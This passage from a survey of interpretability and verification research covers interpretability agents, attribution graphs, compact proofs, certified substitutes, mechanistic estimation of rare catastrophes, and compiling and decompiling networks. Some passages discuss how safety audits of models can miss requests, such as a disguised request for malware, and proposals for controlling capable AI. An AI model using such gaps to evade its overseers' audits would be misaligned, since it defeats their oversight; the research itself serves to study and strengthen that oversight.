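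The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. In one case, an agent studied a network that labels words such as "offer" and "free" as spam. The agent guessed that a component combined evidence from earlier words, and planned to disrupt the component at the spam words to see whether performance fell. The component actually recognises each word separately, but performance would fall in either case, so the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

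Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the tasks as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it changed the network's activity in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent can therefore correctly describe what a network does without investigating how it works.

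In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 assigned the same functions as human researchers had to the 143 components of six published circuits. The agent often agreed with the researchers, but not consistently. Overall, it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and required to answer at once.

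Matching the experts was a poor test. Claude could recite one circuit's details from memory, including the component numbers. Haklay and colleagues therefore mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results for that circuit. Accuracy fell sharply only once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent did use the evidence, but memory may have helped it. The experts were also sometimes wrong. One component, described in the literature as attending to the previous token, gave that token the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts.

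As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of attention heads. If two heads have the same function, swapping them should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings were better than random on all five tasks but worse on average than the experts'. The test doesn't need a published answer, which an agent could copy, but it only checks which heads belong together, not whether the description of them is correct.

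*Mechanist* (August 2026) describes a system that automates even more of the research. A person supplies only a topic, and agents choose the hypotheses and run experiments with a library of 32 methods. A separate agent then checks whether supported conclusions still hold when the method, data or model changes. This check targets the weakness that Khan and colleagues found, although a language model still judges the evidence.

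### How much of the computation a graph captures

If a debugger displays `total = 95`, the program has 95 stored under that name. A tool can record a network's activations just as exactly, but they are thousands of unnamed numbers. Translating them into features introduces approximation, and pruning the graph and labeling what remains adds more.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

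Without error nodes, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original predicted the right token on them with less than 80% confidence. With error nodes the outputs match by construction, so researchers instead measure how much of the influence on the output passes through features rather than errors. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reported a share of 0.617 for its best substitute, averaged over 100 prompts given to the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B-Base. The rest of the influence, more than a third, came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

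The errors are worst on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for password-stealing software with misspellings and random capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. Safety researchers are especially interested in such prompts.

A graph can also omit a cause because it normally contains only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Lindsey's team found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional Michael Batkin, but this method requires researchers to already suspect what to compare.

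An incomplete graph may still help find faults. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to predict from a graph's structure whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct. This only requires the graphs to differ between correct and incorrect steps, and nobody has to label the graphs.

### What intervention tests can catch

Anthropic's researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and rely on interventions in the original model to show when it is wrong. They have some evidence that this works. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). However, when they made the same change in the substitute and original models, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged more and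 more in the layers after that.

The Sacramento result is convincing because the researchers predicted a specific answer that random disruption would be unlikely to produce. Many other tests are weaker because the researchers usually change whole groups of features, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. Some effects on other features also agree with the graph automatically because of how the software makes the change, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

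Even a correct prediction about the output can leave a wrong account standing. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small logical network with known workings. They could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the network's behavior. A smaller example shows why training can favour this. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, and let a network compute, in two layers,

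x = ReLU(a + b − 1) and y = ReLU(x + c − 1).

Here x is 1 if a and b are both 1, and y is 1 if all three inputs are. A faithful substitute would have one feature for x and another for y, and both would be active when all the inputs are 1. But a cross-layer transcoder could use two features that both read the original inputs:

f = ReLU(a + b − c − 1) and g = ReLU(a + b + c − 2).

Feature f contributes to x, while g contributes to both x and y. The two features reproduce x and y for all eight possible inputs and are never active together, so the sparsity penalty is lower than for the faithful version. In the resulting graph, a, b and c lead directly to y, without the step through x.

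Suppose a researcher tests this graph with all three inputs at 1. Removing g's contributions from the original network changes y from 1 to 0, as the graph predicts, so the test doesn't reveal that the graph's account is wrong. Setting only x to 0 would reveal the error, though nothing in the graph suggests trying this. The graph predicts that y will stay at 1, but in the original network y drops to 0.

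Interventions can therefore refute a claim that a feature matters, but they can't show that a graph includes every step that matters. A programmer using a debugger doesn't have this problem, because the source code lists every step. For a network, a stricter test is to base a proof on the explanation, since the proof must also account for whatever the explanation leaves out.

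## Compact proofs: using an explanation of a network to verify it

Gross and colleagues test an explanation of a network by basing a proof on it. A good explanation should help to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy that is close to its true accuracy, with much less computation than running the network on every input. They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

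### A program that computes a safe lower limit

Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Anyone who accepts the argument only has to run the program to get a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

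A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but worthless proof. A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations, and each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64. A useful proof is much shorter and still gives a lower limit on accuracy well above 0.

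Nobody has to trust the explanation behind such a program, because the program assumes the worst wherever the explanation doesn't cover what the network does. A bad explanation therefore leads to a limit that is low but still true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses this to treat compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. A tight limit suggests that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof suggests that it is simple.

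### How the network finds the largest number

These transformers have a single attention head and no MLP layers. The head divides its attention among the four numbers, and what it copies from each one raises or lowers the scores of the 64 possible answers. Gross and colleagues found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, and that copying a number mainly raises that number's own score. The order of the numbers has very little effect, as does the direct path by which the last number influences the scores without going through the attention head.

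For the input 5, 20, 23, 11, the network gives 23 about 41 times as much attention as 20, so it easily picks 23. A harder input is 22, 22, 23, 22. Each 22 gets less attention than the 23, but there are three of them, so together they get about 47% of the attention and the 23 gets 53%. The network still picks the right answer, but small effects that the explanation ignores could change the result.

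### Removing most of the cases

Suppose the largest number is 23, the last number is 11, and the other two are 22 and 7. The program has to show that 23 scores higher than any wrong answer, such as 22. Each number in the input raises or lowers 23's lead over the wrong answer in proportion to its share of attention. The shares all have the same positive denominator, so multiplying the lead by it doesn't change which answer is ahead. After this multiplication, each of the other two numbers contributes a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the other.

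If the rescaled lead is 10 when both remaining numbers are 22, and 30 when both are 7, it must be 20 when one is 22 and the other is 7, so the program doesn't have to check the mixed case. It only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst order for the numbers instead of checking each order. This leaves about 179,000 combinations instead of 16.8 million. The program can check each one faster by calculating the effects of attention, copying and the direct path once and storing them in tables.

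The program counts an input as correct only if the network passes for every simplified version of it. On average, this proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 34 million operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of symbols.

To shorten the proof further, the program has to avoid checking every set of three numbers. It can do this because attention rises steadily with a number's size and hardly depends on the last number in the input. Numbers far below the maximum get so little attention that the program can group them and check only a worst case for the group.

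Grouping makes the limit less tight, but knowledge of the network can partly make up for this. Suppose one part of the network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, give or take 0.1, where y is between 0 and 10. Interval arithmetic finds the worst case for each part separately, 0 and −10.1, and adds them to get a lower limit of −10.1 for the total. A program that uses the fact that the second part depends almost entirely on y can combine the two y terms first and get a limit of −0.1. In the table below, this doubles the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

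| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without combining shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify attention and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |

There are 102 strategies in total: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. The cubic proof also works for longer inputs. It guarantees accuracy of at least 94.1% for networks that pick the largest of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, and each took under two minutes to compute. For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

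Even the cubic proof leaves almost 790,000 four-number inputs unproved, while the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The cubic proof also uses little of the explanation, because most of its savings come from the way attention averages its inputs, which holds for any transformer of this design, whatever it has learned. The shorter proofs rely on the full account of what training produced. They save a further factor of 16, but the accuracy they guarantee is lower by 25 percentage points or more. The experiment shows that an explanation can shorten a proof, but much of the saving comes from the network's design rather than from what researchers had to discover inside it.

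### More faithful explanations give tighter limits

The claim that attention depends only on a number's size is an approximation. The exact attention scores form a table with 64 rows for the last number and 64 columns for the number receiving attention. If the claim were exactly true, every row would be the same, and a list of 64 scores could replace the table of 4,096. In the trained networks, the strongest pattern in the table is of this kind, and it is on average about 620 times as strong as the next.

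The pattern is more dominant in some networks than in others, so Gross and colleagues could compare proofs of about the same length across networks. The limits tended to be tighter where the pattern was more dominant, and the explanation describes those networks more faithfully. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. The proofs could therefore reveal that an explanation fits one network better than another, even when the two have nearly the same accuracy.

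Trying to shorten a proof can also show researchers what they don't understand. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the copying part much without calculating its full table. They knew that the head copied numbers, but not how it distinguished 64 numbers using only 32 activations for each.

### Errors without structure

An explanation that accounts for the main pattern still leaves small errors that look like noise. In the real network these errors usually cancel out, but nobody knows a short proof that they must.

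Suppose each layer has 100 units, and each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. An approximation introduces an error of 0.01 in every unit of the first layer. If the signs of the errors and weights are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the typical error in the next layer is again about 0.01. But if all 100 errors happen to push in the same direction, the result is 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. A proof that treats each layer separately has to allow for this every time:

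| Layers passed | Typical error | Limit that the proof must allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 |

The program could multiply out all the weights to see how the errors actually combine, but then the proof would no longer be short. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and found them even in a one-layer network. The attention table is a product of four matrices, and approximating each one separately gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the true error, so the proof was worthless. With a similarly crude treatment of the leftovers in the direct path, the proved accuracy fell to 0.0003%, compared with about 1.6% for random guessing.

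Gross and colleagues see this as a problem of understanding, because a proof would stay short if someone could explain why the errors cancel. They also suspect that often no such short explanation exists. If so, an explanation could cover everything a person would want to know about a large network and still not be enough to prove anything about it.

### Making the explanation automatically

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one kind of task. Later work on networks that learn group operations, which generalise modular addition, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter limit for the same length of proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up co-written by Gross, describes the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks as the need for a new handwritten proof for each model and task. It outlines a general procedure that would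 produce a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from a single set of features.

The procedure works forward from layer to layer. At each one,

new error ≤ stretch × old error + error added at this layer,

where "stretch" is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer can triple an error and adds 0.1 of its own, the limit after four layers is 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and then 4.0. With current crosscoders, the procedure gives no useful limit for a whole model, although the limits for individual MLP layers are informative.

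Part of the error added at each layer comes from features that affect the same unit. For example, if one feature sends 1 to a ReLU and another sends −1, the unit outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. A proof that treats the features separately would predict ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. The paper therefore adds a penalty to the crosscoder's training so that one feature dominates at each unit.

In a story-writing model with about 33 million weights, the largest feature's share of the activity at a unit rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. Such crosscoders should be easier to use in proofs. However, even with all the features kept, the share of the model's performance that the crosscoders recovered fell from an average of over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

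### Certifying the substitute for a layer

An explanation in terms of features usually describes a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, so it applies to the model only if the two behave alike. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a neural network verifier to measure how much the two can differ. They prove that their algorithm is sound, meaning that if it certifies a limit δ, each of the substitute's output activations is within δ of the original's everywhere in a given region. Despite the paper's title, they do not prove that mechanistic interpretability must fail.

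The theorem covers one layer and one region at a time. To build a region, Ladner and Althoff take a sentence and replace some words with synonyms or have a language model rephrase it. They then record the lowest and highest value each activation takes at a chosen word across these versions. The region consists of all combinations of values within those ranges, and the verifier compares the layer with its substitute throughout the region. They used Lean to check the steps they added to the verification method.

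Before certifying anything, they checked whether the same features stay active. They tested nine substitutes for five openly available models with 124 million to 2.6 billion weights. For each substitute, they compared the 20 strongest features for the original sentence with the 20 strongest at the worst point their search found in the box. When one word was replaced with a synonym, an average of about 11 of the 20 features remained for the GPT-2 autoencoder and about 18 for the GPT-2 transcoder. When a language model had rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to about 5 and 14.

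The main example is the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", in which "somebody" may replace "someone". In Google's Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" had labels related to biology, such as "cellular processes & molecular biology". The search found a point in the box where none of the four was among the top eight. A safety auditor who relied on the labels might then miss what the request was about.

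This is weaker evidence about paraphrases than it seems, because a box contains every combination of the recorded values, including combinations that no sentence produces. If one synonym changes the first activation and another changes the second, the box also contains a point with both changes. The search for bad points could return any point in the box, and the paper gives no sentence that produces the point it found without the biology features. Listing what happens to the features for the actual paraphrases would be more informative.

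A change of features also does not always mean that the substitute is unfaithful. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word for 21% of the sentences with a single synonym swapped in, and a faithful substitute should change when the model does. Ladner and Althoff make this point, and therefore certify the difference between the substitute and the model.

That difference grew in later layers, to a level they consider arguably too high for meaningful interpretation. The verifier's looseness does not fully explain the growth, because the largest differences they actually found grew as well. They then trained the substitute for layer 6 of GPT-2 to agree with the model throughout each box, which cut the certified limit by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14.

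Even so, the median limit after training was about 50, while the boxes typically allowed each activation to move by only about 0.7 in either direction. The verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest. These guarantees don't yet support much confidence in the labels.

The method is useful for compact proofs because it gives a sound limit on the error that one layer's explanation adds, but it does not solve the problem of combining layers. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from recorded activations instead of calculating which activations can reach that layer. Combining layers would require every possible output of one layer to lie inside the next layer's box, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the box is about five times too small. Larger boxes would loosen the certified limits, so the problem of accumulating errors would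 return. Their guarantees also concern small changes to particular sentences, while Gross and colleagues proved limits on accuracy over all inputs.

It is an open mathematical question whether every network with a striking property has a usable explanation. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group that funded the project by Gross and colleagues, has proposed a "no-coincidence" conjecture, which is roughly that if a property would almost never arise by chance, there is short evidence for it that a program can check. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose certain random networks as a test case, because their outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Disproving the conjecture would establish a more fundamental limit than anything in the paper by Ladner and Althoff.

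### Estimates in place of proofs

A proof that must assume all errors go in the same direction may establish nothing useful. One response is to assume the errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which gives an estimate instead of a proof. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network. Averaging the network's outputs on random inputs also gives an estimate, but it doesn't explain why the average is what it is.

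For example, we can calculate the exact average output of the network for the maximum of two numbers without running it. The network outputs b + ReLU(a − b). Suppose a and b are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then a − b also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 2, and a standard formula gives the average of its ReLU as √2/√(2π), or about 0.564. Since b averages 0, this is also the network's average output.

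For four numbers, the network finds the larger number in each of two pairs, then takes the larger of those two results. Each result has a mean of 0.564 and a variance of about 0.68, but its distribution is no longer exactly a bell curve. If we treat it as one anyway, the same formula gives an average final output of 1.030, compared with the true value of 1.029. We would typically have to run the network on more than a million random samples to get that close.

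The group's method, cumulant propagation, works in a similar way but also tracks correlations and finer deviations from the bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies it to networks with random weights. For a fixed number of layers, if the layers are wide enough, the method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor of the layer width. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations that sampling did. But it often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had tuned the program for the hardware.

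Estimates could be especially valuable for rare events. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Sampling would take around 10^18 runs to find a single case, but a few million runs are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately. In the tests on random networks, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation, with a relative error below 30%.

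The group's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a suitable explanation always lets a mechanistic method do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation may be as long as the network's list of weights and, unlike in circuit tracing, doesn't have to make sense to a person.

### From random to trained networks

So far, the Alignment Research Center's strongest results are for random networks, in which deviations from the bell curve are small and predictable. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, but again for random networks. These methods ignore the structure that training creates in a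 network.

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, shows how difficult even tiny trained networks are to understand. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two numbers, a network with 10 weights effectively subtracts one number from the other, but for some inputs it multiplies them by very slightly different amounts. From that difference, researchers estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

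A network with 432 weights does the same task for ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers found units that store the largest number so far, and others that calculate the maximum with one number left out. The second kind is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest. They built a network by hand from this idea, with 99% accuracy. But they could account for only 5 of the trained network's 16 units, and even for those they had not dealt with the approximation errors. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

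### What an estimate does not guarantee

When Gross and colleagues prove an accuracy of 95.3%, the true accuracy cannot be lower, whereas an estimate of 95.3% could be too high or too low. The theoretical results on random networks limit the average error over many networks, so a particular network can have a larger error.

If the second pair in the four-number example is always a copy of the first, the average output is only 0.564, but a method that assumes the pairs are independent still gives 1.030. In the catastrophe example, if the three conditions always occur together, the probability is 10^−6 instead of 10^−18. A proof would have to establish that the conditions are independent before it could multiply their probabilities.

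The explanation could describe such a connection, but in the group's plan the estimator would not check whether the explanation is true. A second program would monitor the training run and build the explanation as the network develops, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on that program working properly. A certificate, by contrast, does not have to come from a trusted program. The Alignment Research Center considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, but expects that this would multiply the computing time by the size of the network's description. That would be far too slow even for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

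## Translating programs into networks and networks into programs

Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates are made specially for networks, and translation might make some of these tools unnecessary. If software could turn a trained network into ordinary code, programmers could read the code, run it in a debugger and prove it correct in Dafny or Lean. Translating code into a network is easier, and it gives researchers networks whose workings they know in advance.

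### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes it as a way to specify a transformer's weights in a readable form. Some RASP operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Two others together act as an attention head, with `select` marking the pairs of positions that meet a condition and `aggregate` averaging the values at the marked positions. A RASP program can't repeat a step until a condition is met, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

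Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, give a four-line program for sorting a list of numbers. With plainer names for its variables, it is:

`no_larger = select(tokens, tokens, <=)`

`place = selector_width(no_larger)`

`belongs_here = select(place, indices, ==)`

`sorted_list = aggregate(belongs_here, tokens)`

Suppose the input is 30, 10, 20. For each number, the first line marks every number in the list that is no larger. The second line counts the marks, and the counts, 3, 1 and 2, are the numbers' places in the sorted list. The third line finds the number that belongs in each place, and the fourth copies it there, so the output is 10, 20, 30. If the list is 3, 1, 3, both 3s go to third place and second place stays empty. Lindner and colleagues fix this by adding to each number a small multiple of its position, so that no two are equal.

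### Compiled networks as test objects

Tracr, a compiler built at Google DeepMind, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It first determines how the operations depend on each other and which values each can produce. It then builds an MLP or attention block for each operation, arranges the blocks in layers, and gives each variable its own directions in the network's activations so that variables don't interfere with each other.

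The compiled sorting program has two attention layers. The first works with an MLP layer to count. Attention can only average, so the network has to count indirectly. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and three marked numbers, the start marker gets 1/4 of it, which the MLP layer converts to a count of 3. The second attention layer moves each number to its place.

An interpretability tool applied to a compiled network should recover the program from which the network was compiled. One team has used Tracr to evaluate an automatic circuit-finding method, and Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on small networks that serve the same purpose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote and another of 86 programs with their compiled networks.

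Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a tool that works on them may still fail on trained networks. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat compiled networks as a minimum test for such tools. To make the compiled networks more realistic, they trained a compression step that represented a network's variables in fewer dimensions, with a penalty whenever a layer's output differed from the original. A network that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x" shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse.

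The compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but training had made its algorithm slightly different from the source program's, despite a penalty designed to prevent this. The original network had a separate direction for each possible position in the list, while the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single number.

### From a small network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, translate in the other direction. Their system MIPS, developed in Tegmark's group at MIT, turns a small trained network into Python automatically. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS has four steps:

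1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task and makes no mistakes on a batch of 65,536 test examples.
2. It looks for a simpler set of weights that computes the same function, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It replaces the hidden states with bits or whole numbers. For example, if the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the states can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
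4. It tabulates how each state and input lead to the next state, searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and puts the formula into a Python loop.

For a network that adds two binary numbers, some 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS called them a and b and found these formulas:

`next_a = b ^ c ^ d`

`next_b = b+c+d>1`

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, and `^` gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The bit a is the digit to write down and b is the carry, so the network had learned the addition method taught in school. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program starts from the right, where 1 and 1 give 0 with a carry of 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, plus the carry also give 0 with a carry of 1. That last carry becomes the leading digit, so the result is 100, which is 4.

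MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures happened during extraction. The results varied greatly with the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or add up earlier numbers | 13 | 13 |
| Simulate simple physical motion | 4 | 3 |
| Add two binary numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Add two numbers in base 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 5 | 0 |
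| Keep a running total modulo 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Divide a binary number by 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Find the largest, smallest or most frequent number so far | 5 | 0 |

Some failures came from noise. If the table in the fourth step has a few wrong entries, no simple formula fits it, although a person looking at the table might still guess the rule. In other cases the hidden states never formed clusters. A network can find the most frequent digit by keeping a running quantity that can take any value, which MIPS can't turn into bits or whole numbers. MIPS also failed on the task of tracking the largest number so far, which takes one comparison per step in code.

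For comparison, Michaud and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo example lists and asked it to write the programs. It solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS had learned its algorithms from examples alone, without any human-written code.

### Decompiling transformers

Transformers are harder to translate. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) warns that a task may have a short RASP program and still be hard for a transformer to learn, because large transformers start by mixing many computations chaotically. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained transformers with those of their own RASP programs, and *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the patterns only partly matched when the task was reversing a list.

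Several earlier decompilers worked only on networks made by Tracr or on transformers designed to be easy to read. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with ordinary small transformers in the style of GPT-2, most with one, two or four layers and activations of 16, 64 or 256 numbers.

Their method first rewrites the whole network in a dialect called D-RASP, which allows fractions and weighted attention. The rewriting is exact if simpler linear steps can replace the network's normalisation steps. But the program needs separate lines for each path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent letter, a one-layer network became 56 lines and a four-layer network became 16,201,616.

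The second stage removes everything that hardly affects the output and replaces tables of weights with named operations where possible. Both networks then shrank to the same three lines. The first computes what fraction of the text each letter makes up, the second uses the fractions as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. For "abac", the fractions are 0.5 for a and 0.25 each for b and c, so the prediction is a. MIPS failed on similar tasks because it could not represent fractions.

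Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. In eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network also worked on the longer inputs, and the method recovered a program. It failed on the other three. Of 17 tasks about formal languages, such as checking nested brackets, 14 had a network that worked on longer inputs, and the method recovered programs for nine of those. No network that failed on longer inputs could be decompiled across the full range of lengths. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that networks generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a simple algorithm.

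One network learned to copy a string in which no symbol repeats. At each position, its program records the preceding symbol, then finds where the current symbol appeared earlier and outputs the symbol that followed it. A language model could complete "Aunt" with "Sally" in the same way if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. The sorting network learned a different program from the one Tracr compiles. It outputs the list one number at a time, and after each number it looks for the smallest number larger than the one it just output.

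However, a program needs to match the network's response on only 90% of random inputs to count as a success. This may be enough to explain a network, but a program that differs on one input in ten is not a reliable copy. The sorting program also contains one step that the method could not name, which the researchers interpreted from sample inputs and outputs.

Huang and colleagues do not expect anyone to turn a whole language model into a simple RASP program, because its training data include grammar, facts about the world and many other things. They think a language model might contain small programs for particular tasks, such as copying, but have not yet tried to extract any.

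### Deploying the code instead of the network

MIPS was a first step in a larger plan. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that powerful AI systems should mostly run as proved code, with neural networks used to discover what the code should do. Networks are good at learning because small changes to their weights change their score smoothly, which makes it possible to calculate which changes will improve it. A search through Python programs lacks this guidance, and the number of possible programs is enormous. But a network no longer needs this advantage once it has found a good algorithm, and Tegmark and Omohundro argue that ordinary code could then run the same algorithm just as efficiently on similar hardware.

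In one plan, a network first learns the task. People write the specification, with help from AI. An AI system then turns what the network has learned into code and proves that the code meets the specification. The code is deployed instead of the network, and secure hardware blocks any program without a valid proof. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

Michaud and colleagues carried out nearly the whole plan for binary addition. They rewrote the extracted program in Dafny by hand and proved that it agrees with ordinary addition. They claim that the program adds any binary numbers, but their proof covers only ten-digit numbers, and a computer could have checked all of the roughly one million pairs without a proof. Every step from training to proof worked, though the task was one that any programmer could have coded directly.

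Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only guaranteed way to control very capable AI. They reason that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable attacker may find it. But a proof may exist and have more cases than any computer could list, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

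### Skills without a short program

A network that recognises dogs can always be trivially written as code. For example, every multiplication and addition in VGG-16 could be printed as Python, with its 138 million weights as constants, but the result would be just as hard to understand as the network. The plan requires a much shorter program that recognises dogs about as well, and nobody knows whether one exists.

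Some knowledge would translate easily into a program, such as the capitals of fifty states, which fit in a table with fifty lines. But recognising a dog may depend on thousands of weak clues about fur, outline and posture, and leaving out any one of them might slightly reduce accuracy. Weiss and colleagues write that no programming language would let people write a strong language model or translation system by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, but they conclude that researchers should extract the knowledge these systems have learned. They cite rapid progress in interpretability and hope that AI systems will take over the work.

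Nobody could prove that even a short program recognises dogs correctly, because it is hard to specify in pixels what a dog is. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with goals that are easier to specify, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

### Long programs and missing cases

Extracted code can be correct and still unreadable. One version of a MIPS program that adds the last five numbers has five variables, with starting values such as 198 and 483, and lines like

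`next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`

After MIPS simplified the network's weights, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them. Pruning similarly simplified the 16-million-line translation, but it worked poorly on networks that had not learned a general rule.

Nobody has to read code once it has a proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro could reply, but finding the proof is easier when the program has clear parts. They note that if the number of possible proofs doubles with each added step, searching for one 40-step proof involves about a trillion candidates, while searching for two separate 20-step proofs involves only about two million. The adder was easy to divide because one of its variables is the carry. A program made of millions of unexplained decimals has no obvious places to divide it, and proving something about it is much the same problem that neural network verifiers already face.

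*On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a more general suspicion that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is probably impossible. The SymCrypt proofs suggest that size alone does not make such proofs impossible, since engineers could verify 16,700 lines of code one function at a time.

An extracted program may also disagree with its network on untested inputs. For ten-digit binary addition, the test batch in MIPS could include at most about 6% of the possible pairs. This matters if people keep using the network and rely on the code to explain it, because any disagreement could hide a dangerous behaviour. It doesn't matter if they deploy the code instead, since the proof covers every allowed input.

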